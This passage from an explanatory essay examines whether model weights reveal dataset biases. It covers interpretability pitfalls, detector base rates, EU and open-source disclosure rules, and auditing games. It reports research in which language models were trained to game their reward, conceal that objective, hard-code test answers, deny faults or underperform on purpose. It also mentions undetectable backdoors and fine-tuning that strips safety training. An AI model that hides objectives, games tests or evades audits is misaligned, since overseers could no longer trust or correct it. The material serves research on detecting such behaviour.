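All these defences require the training log, so an auditor who has only the finished weights cannot recompute the training steps. Access to the checkpoints, batches and training code would remove most of the uncertainty about which data the developer used, but Suliman and colleagues note that repeating every step may be impossible for large language models.

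### When an association is a bias

Even an auditor who knows exactly how a model uses a feature may not know whether that use is a flaw. The hospital-tag classifier, with its weight of 4.39, labels every tagged scan ill and every other scan healthy. It is right 90% of the time at the hospitals that supplied the data, but 50% of the time at hospitals where half of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones have the tag. The weights are the same in both places, so whether the tag is a shortcut depends on where the classifier will be used. Testing it on scans from those hospitals would show whether it is one.

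An association can also be accurate in the target population and still be unacceptable. Suppose a car insurer's model predicts a higher risk for young men, and they do have more accidents. More data would confirm the association. Whether the insurer may charge them more depends on the law and on what people consider fair, so two countries could judge the same model differently.

The same problem arises with word vectors, whose gender associations follow the share of women in each occupation. Using them to rank job applicants requires a different standard from using them to describe the labour market, because an applicant's chances should not depend on how many women already do the job. An auditor therefore has to state a standard before calling an association a bias. The standard might be a target population, a causal account like the one that explained the asthma term, or a legal rule.

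A model can give weight to a feature that has no association with the label, as Haufe's example of a noise-cancelling sensor shows. An auditor needs data to find out whether a feature predicts the label, but can test whether the model's output depends on the feature by changing it and running the model. Neither test shows whether that dependence is fair.

### Parts read in isolation

A single number in a model can look like evidence of a bias that the rest of the model cancels. If a classifier's last layer adds 3 to the scores for both "ill" and "healthy", the two additions cancel, although the first would look like a strong tendency to diagnose illness if read alone. Han and colleagues note that adding the same constant to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

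The same problem can affect whole components of a language model. An attention layer averages the vectors of earlier tokens, and the attention pattern is each token's share of that average. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies small transformers trained on strings of brackets, such as "[()]". To predict a closing bracket, the model has to know the most recent bracket that is still open. A programmer would keep a list of open brackets and look at the last entry. Earlier researchers had seen attention patterns that resemble this method, with most of the attention on the last open bracket.

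Wen and colleagues proved that a model does not need such a pattern. For two-layer transformers with a simplified first layer, they showed that perfect predictions on strings of any length depend on a balance condition, which requires the contributions of each matched pair of brackets to cancel. A model can meet this condition while paying equal attention to every token. For example, if "(" adds 1 to a count of round brackets and ")" subtracts 1, the count returns to 0 after "[()", leaving only the square bracket. A full solution needs separate counts for each level of nesting. Someone who looked only at the equal attention might conclude that the model had learned nothing about brackets.

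Trained models also varied widely. All the models in the main experiments were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble the programmer's method. When the researchers trained the same architecture from 40 random starting points, the patterns differed from each other by an average of 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the model received position information, compared with 2.85 for patterns made of random numbers. Fixing the first layer in a simple form reduced the average difference to 0.24, so a more restricted design can make the results much more consistent.

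Attention patterns are activations, but Wen and colleagues also proved a result about weights. Given two transformers that do different things and a much larger transformer with random weights, one can very probably make two copies of the large model, one imitating each smaller transformer, by setting some weights in each copy to zero. For any weight matrix chosen in advance, this can be done so that the matrix is identical in both copies, and an auditor who examined only that matrix could not tell them apart. The proof does not show that such pairs are common among trained models, and it does not apply to an auditor who examines all the matrices together.

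In the same study, combining several parts of the model did help. The researchers used the first layer's outputs and several matrices of the second to calculate how far each model departed from the balance condition. Models that departed further tended to do worse on strings about 16 times longer than those in training. But they could build this measure only because they knew the rules of the bracket language and had worked out what a correct model must do. For most tasks, an auditor would have to run the model on unusual inputs, such as very long strings, to find the same weakness.

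### Several explanations for one network

If an auditor considers the whole network, its weights describe the calculation completely. The description is too long to understand, however, so researchers look for a simpler explanation, and there may be more than one. A small network can show this. It receives two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. Its four hidden neurons output zero whenever their sum is negative:

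$$a = x_1 - x_2, \qquad b = x_2 - x_1, \qquad c = x_1 + x_2, \qquad e = x_1 + x_2 - 1$$

The network's score is ½(a + b) + ½(c − 2e), and it answers "yes" if the score is above 0.25. The score is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The first half, ½(a + b), checks whether either input is 1 without the other, and the second half, ½(c − 2e), checks whether at least one input is 1 but not both. Removing either half lowers the score for "yes" from 1 to ½, which is still above 0.25, so every answer stays right. Each half explains all the network's answers, so there is no single correct circuit.

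In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how common this is in trained networks. They trained networks on simple logical rules like this one, and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They then tried two approaches that researchers use to explain networks. The first finds a circuit that reproduces the network's answers and then interprets its neurons. The second starts with a possible algorithm and searches for where the network carries it out. Neither approach gave a unique result. With the first, several circuits reproduced the answers without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. With the second, several algorithms passed the usual tests perfectly, and the same algorithm could be found in different parts of the same network.

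Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique to be useful. If two explanations make the same predictions about new inputs, an auditor may not care which one is right. If their predictions differ, the choice matters, and the auditor can test them. For example, if only one explanation of a medical classifier involves the hospital tag, changing the tag on some scans will show whether the diagnosis depends on it.

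Explanations of a real language model can also disagree. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined GPT-2 small on a task where the model must identify which of two people in a sentence received something. Mahale ran published circuit-finding methods with 15,840 combinations of reasonable settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed procedure then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour comes from and how many parts are involved. Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to many parts, mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) attributed it to a few parts, mainly in the late layers.

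Some of this disagreement arises because the size of the circuits depends heavily on the settings. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by layer, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. The circuits were more consistent than random ones of the same size, so they contain information about the model. The study covers a single task in a single small model, but other studies have found similar instability. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report that small changes to the input data or settings produce very different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes the same problem in circuits for visual concepts when researchers swap the example images for equivalent ones, and proposes a method with guarantees of stability. An auditor can at least repeat an analysis with different settings and report how often the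 conclusion changes.

Researchers often test an explanation of a model by changing an activation inside the network and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test can confirm a false explanation, so studying inputs and activations as well as weights does not guarantee a correct one.

One example is a language model that chooses between "is" and "are". The choice should depend on whether the subject is singular or plural, not on its gender. Suppose one activation is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman but doesn't affect the verb, while a second is −0.5 for a singular subject and produces "are" only when it is positive. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5), "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), and the model continues both with "is".

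A researcher looking for the cause of the verb may settle on the diagonal direction between these two activations. The two sentences differ by 2 in the first activation and 0 in the second, and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). If the researcher transfers this part from the woman's sentence to the man's, the result is (0, 0.5), and the model now outputs "are". It looks as if gender determines the verb, though it never does with ordinary sentences.

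Sutter and colleagues found such false features in real language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. The simplest safeguard is to change the input instead of the activations. For example, replacing "man" with "woman" in many sentences would show that the verb does not change.

### Alarms and clean results

A detector that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 2% of models have a certain flaw, and a detector catches 90% of the flawed models but also raises an alarm for 10% of the sound ones. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 models.

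| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 98 | 882 | 980 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are right, or about 16%. On a test set where half the models are flawed, which is a convenient split for researchers, 90% of the same detector's alarms are right. A published accuracy is therefore little help in judging how far to trust an alarm unless the auditor also knows how common the flaw is among the models they examine. Good estimates of how common a flaw is are rare for natural dataset biases.

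If a second detector has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first's, about 62% of the models flagged by both are flawed. Two detectors trained on the same collection of networks will probably share many errors, so the second would add less. Running the 116 flagged models on data from their intended use would be a better check, and much less work than testing all 1,000.

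In the same example, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 2% to about 0.2%, assuming the detector was built to find that kind of flaw. The detector may flag models with an unfamiliar flaw no more often than it flags sound models, in which case a clean result would leave the chance at 2%.

Flaws are harder to find when someone has hidden them deliberately. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours provably cannot be found efficiently, even with full access to the model. Test runs are unlikely to reveal them without the input that triggers them. Controlling the training, or checking a full record of it, including the data, code and checkpoints, would give better protection.

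### Small networks, planted faults and known starting points

The most convincing results usually depend on at least one advantage that an ordinary audit lacks. IFBiD detected planted biases in small networks. Pearce and colleagues found overfitting that had not been planted, but only in a tiny bilinear network. Introspection adapters work on a much larger model, but they mostly reveal changes made since a known starting point.

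Under-trained tokens are the main exception. Land and Bartolo found them in models with billions of weights, without planting them or comparing the weights to a starting model. Their method works at this size because every vector it examines belongs to a known token and training leaves a simple trace in unused vectors. With a bias in the hidden layers, the auditor doesn't know which neurons to examine or what the trace would look like. There appears to be no clear case of an unplanted dataset bias being found in the hidden layers of a large language model from its weights alone.

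These limits may partly reflect a lack of suitable tests. When a model's training data are secret, outsiders cannot check claims about them, so they cannot tell a method that works from one that produces good guesses. Models with published data, such as OLMo, allow a fairer test. Researchers could record the biases they infer from the weights before examining the data and running the model to check them. Published checkpoints would also show when a suspected trace appeared in the weights, which could help separate the effects of the data from those of the training procedure.

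## Does access to weights make a model transparent?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can look for flaws without the developer's permission. The hope that this makes the model transparent depends on an argument with four steps:

1. A flaw in the data or the training procedure leaves a trace in the weights.
2. Someone can find and read the trace.
3. The reader can tell that the trace is a flaw and not a harmless pattern.
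4. The reader has access to the weights and can get the flaw corrected.

A flaw is corrected only if all four steps succeed. If each step worked for 80% of the flaws that reached it, only 41% of flaws would be corrected. The asthma term in the pneumonia model could be corrected because the researchers saw it, knew how hospitals treat asthma and were able to change the weight themselves. A loan applicant turned down by a bank's secret model can't read or change its weights.

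### The case for looking inside

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes an influential version of the argument from Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger warns that the post is his own interpretation of what Olah believes. Olah's main reason for wanting to understand networks was that developers could then examine what a model has learned before releasing it. If they found that it had learned a dangerous proxy for the intended goal, they could discard it and try again.

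Olah wanted to find such flaws reliably, so his team practised with an *auditing game*. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it classified pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another researcher had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without seeing any of the network's errors.

He was also unusually optimistic that people can read large networks. He thought that with enough effort, people could translate a network into code they understand, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. He expected networks to become easier to understand as they improve, up to about human ability, because weaker ones can't form clear concepts. His case for auditing excludes models that actively try to deceive the tools, and it also doesn't hold for provably undetectable backdoors.

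Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar case about jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. People can currently discover a jailbreak only by trying it. He argues that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

Olah was thinking mainly of researchers checking networks they already had. Auditors from outside a company first have to get access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that these auditors need more than the ability to send a model questions. This *black-box* access tends to miss unexpected failures because someone has to think of the questions. With *white-box* access, which includes the weights, activations and gradients, auditors can calculate which inputs are most likely to make the model fail.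 They can also fine-tune the model to see whether abilities the developer suppressed come back.

For example, an auditor may worry that a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor without access to the weights can only collect conversations and look for signs of this. Access to the weights would also let the auditor train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's activations. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier could do so, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander in this way.

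These techniques are a reason to give auditors the weights, but nearly all of them involve running the model, so they are not evidence that auditors can find much by analysing the weights alone.

### A game with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic played a version of the auditing game with a language model. They trained the model to exploit flaws in how training rewarded it, much like the model with 52 habits described earlier, and then to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective.

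This is an impressive result for a model that had learned to hide its objective, but the count doesn't show how much the weights contributed. A later Anthropic paper, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), gives some idea. It describes an AI agent that investigated the same model and could chat with it, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. The agent found the objective in 13% of its runs. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings.

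Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. The game is therefore good evidence that audits can work when they use both a model's internals and its training data, but much weaker evidence of what someone could do with a downloaded model and no access to the data.

Even the internal evidence only gave the agent a hypothesis to test. In one investigation, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often. The agent confirmed this when it asked for advice about a trip to Switzerland and the model suggested packing bottled water.

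The success rates may be too high or too low for other models. Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, which could have inflated their scores. But the agents also tended to fixate on early guesses and lost track of long investigations, which a person might not do.

### Tools for an auditing agent

AuditBench allows a broader comparison of tools. Its 56 models combine 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it. Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate every model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour in each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

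| Extra tool | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The model continues plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The model continues an answer whose first words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Petri | The agent reads transcripts of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
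| Honesty steering | The tool shifts activations in a direction linked to honest answers | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use a second language model to write many varied prompts, and don't examine the internals of the model being studied. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chatting.

The five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

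The agent sometimes failed even after a tool had found a real clue. One group of models faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hard-coded answers. Honesty steering, by contrast, made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

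Internal tools helped in other cases. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one version, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by chatting, in eight with the sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 15.

Publishing a model's weights can help auditors even if they never examine the weights themselves. The best tools require control over the exact text a model receives, such as the first words of its own answer. Anyone who runs a downloaded model has this control, but a company's chat service may not offer it.

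The ranking of tools could also change. In a separate evaluation on AuditBench, the introspection adapters described earlier did slightly better than the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite another auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

All these rates probably overstate how well the tools would work in a real audit. An auditor would have to investigate all ten guesses, most of them wrong, and wouldn't know that the model had a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than flaws that develop more gradually.

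### Do people notice the errors of a readable model?

AuditBench models are hard to read, but people might do better with a formula that has only a few named weights. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 online participants used a linear model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments.

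Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for almost all the apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom, which is far too much. Participants who saw the model's weights could see the cause of this error, but in the first experiment they corrected the price less than participants who saw only the prediction (p = 0.003). The second experiment, which used prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

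People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at predicting its output. But for ordinary apartments, they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, although participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model.

In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway. Again there was no significant difference in how far people moved between the readable two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's prediction for the unusual apartment.

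The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that pricing the apartment first had made them look at it properly. To test this, they warned some participants in the fourth experiment that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights did worse than those who didn't, as before, but with it there was no significant difference.

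The participants were laypeople using one simple model to price one apartment at a time, and doctors or professional auditors might behave differently. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in the test because they had seen how much weight the model gave to bathrooms and knew it would get the price wrong. Seeing the same weights distracted the participants, so readable weights seem to help people who are looking for flaws, but users busy with individual decisions may not notice the flaws on their own.

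### Weights compared with other disclosures

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have *outside-the-box* access, meaning access to information about how the developer built and uses the model. This includes training data, code, documentation and internal test results. The hospital-tag classifier shows how much these disclosures can differ.

| Disclosure | What an auditor could learn about the tag | What would still be missing |
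|---|---|---|
| Permission to query the model | Adding a tag to a scan raises the predicted risk | A reason to try adding a tag |
| Final weights and feature names | The tag has a weight of 4.39 | Whether the tag is a shortcut or a real sign of illness |
| Checkpoints saved during training | The tag's weight grew from the first update | Which scans caused the growth |
| Training data | The tag is on 45 of 50 ill scans and 5 of 50 healthy ones | How strongly the finished model relies on it |
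| Documentation | Most of the ill patients came from the hospital that uses the tag | Anything the developer didn't notice or record |

In a deep network, the second row would be much less informative because no weight is labelled "tag", but the row for training data would stay the same. This is the main reason data are usually the better disclosure for finding a dataset bias. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used public datasets that found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. An auditor with only the weights of a model trained on these datasets would have had little chance of finding this material.

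An auditor who found every imbalance in a dataset would still have to test the model to learn which ones matter. Some imbalances hardly affect a network, as Zhang and colleagues found with their face classifiers.

Documentation is most useful for deciding what to test. If a developer's records show that all the people who rated a model's answers came from one social group, an auditor can look for that group's biases in the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors can better check a developer's claim to have fixed a flaw if they have the weights from before and after the fix and the data used for it.

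### The European Union's summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act now requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should make the data more transparent and help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights.

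Providers have to fill in a template, which the Commission describes as a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template is six pages long and has three parts. The first covers the provider, the model and the types of data. The second covers where the data came from: public and private datasets, material collected from websites, user data, synthetic data and any other sources. The third covers how the provider dealt with limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content.

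The EU duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026, so compliance may have improved since that count.

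Blankvoort and colleagues worry that providers might delay publication or give deliberately vague answers. They propose 242 checks for judging whether a summary is clear, complete and usable. Even a perfect summary would miss many dataset biases, because the law asks for broad coverage rather than technical detail. A summary might show that a model was trained mostly on websites in one language. But if the rule applied to the hospital-tag classifier, its developer could name both hospitals and fill in every field honestly without mentioning the tag.

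### The Open Source AI Definition

In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, released version 1.0 of a voluntary standard, *The Open Source AI Definition*. For published weights to count as open source under this definition, the developer must also provide the code used to produce them and information about the training data.

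The developer doesn't have to release the data. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) explains that the information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A release candidate of the definition specified that this includes where all the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned them, and where others can get any data that are public or for sale. This could be much more useful to an auditor than the EU's summary, because biases often start in how data are labelled or selected. OpenAI's one-line description of the data behind gpt-oss would presumably not be detailed enough.

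The Open Source Initiative gives practical reasons for not requiring developers to release the training data itself. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* argues that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems trained only on open data. *Explaining the concept of Data information* adds that anyone who distributes a large dataset internationally has to deal with privacy law, copyright, patents and trade secrets. Publishing medical scans to reveal a hospital tag, for example, could also expose the patients.

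The compromise did not satisfy everyone. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* reports that critics want all the training data to be public. They say that without it, others cannot fully reproduce a model, and transparency and security suffer. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) welcomes the definition as a starting point but calls its data-sharing requirements contentious.

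Some companies have published weights without meeting even the weaker requirement. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* notes that Meta released its Llama models without information about their training data.

### Are open weights enough for scrutiny?

If Olah is right that people can translate a whole network into readable code, open weights would let anyone check what a model computes without relying on the developer's honesty or on an auditor the developer chose. That would be a large improvement over only being able to query the model. But an auditor would still need outside information to tell a flaw from a real pattern, as with the hospital tag.

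Others doubt that auditors usually need the weights. While lobbying the EU in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more moderate. It treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because the outputs show how the system behaves and the same tests work on any kind of model. It also points out that black-box access avoids some of the risks of stronger access, and examines when auditors need more.

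AuditBench partly supports this view, since the best tools it tested did not examine the model's internals. But reading the pneumonia model's terms revealed problems that its test score did not, which supports the opposite view.

Casper and colleagues think thorough audits need both white-box and outside-the-box access, but they don't conclude that developers should publish everything. A leak could reveal trade secrets or help people misuse a model. They also cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid a language model's safety training. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model this way, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

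They propose ways to give auditors access without this risk. Auditors could send their analyses to the developer's computers, which would run them on the model without letting anyone copy the weights. This is difficult because some results could allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices under contracts with penalties for leaks, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

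Restricted access requires the public to trust the auditors and whoever selects them. Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit what auditors see unless the law requires otherwise. With open weights, any researcher can check an auditor's claims about the model, and anyone who finds a flaw can try to repair their own copy. But they can't make the developer or other users adopt the repair. If a hospital already uses the model to diagnose patients, someone with authority over the hospital or the developer has to act on the finding.
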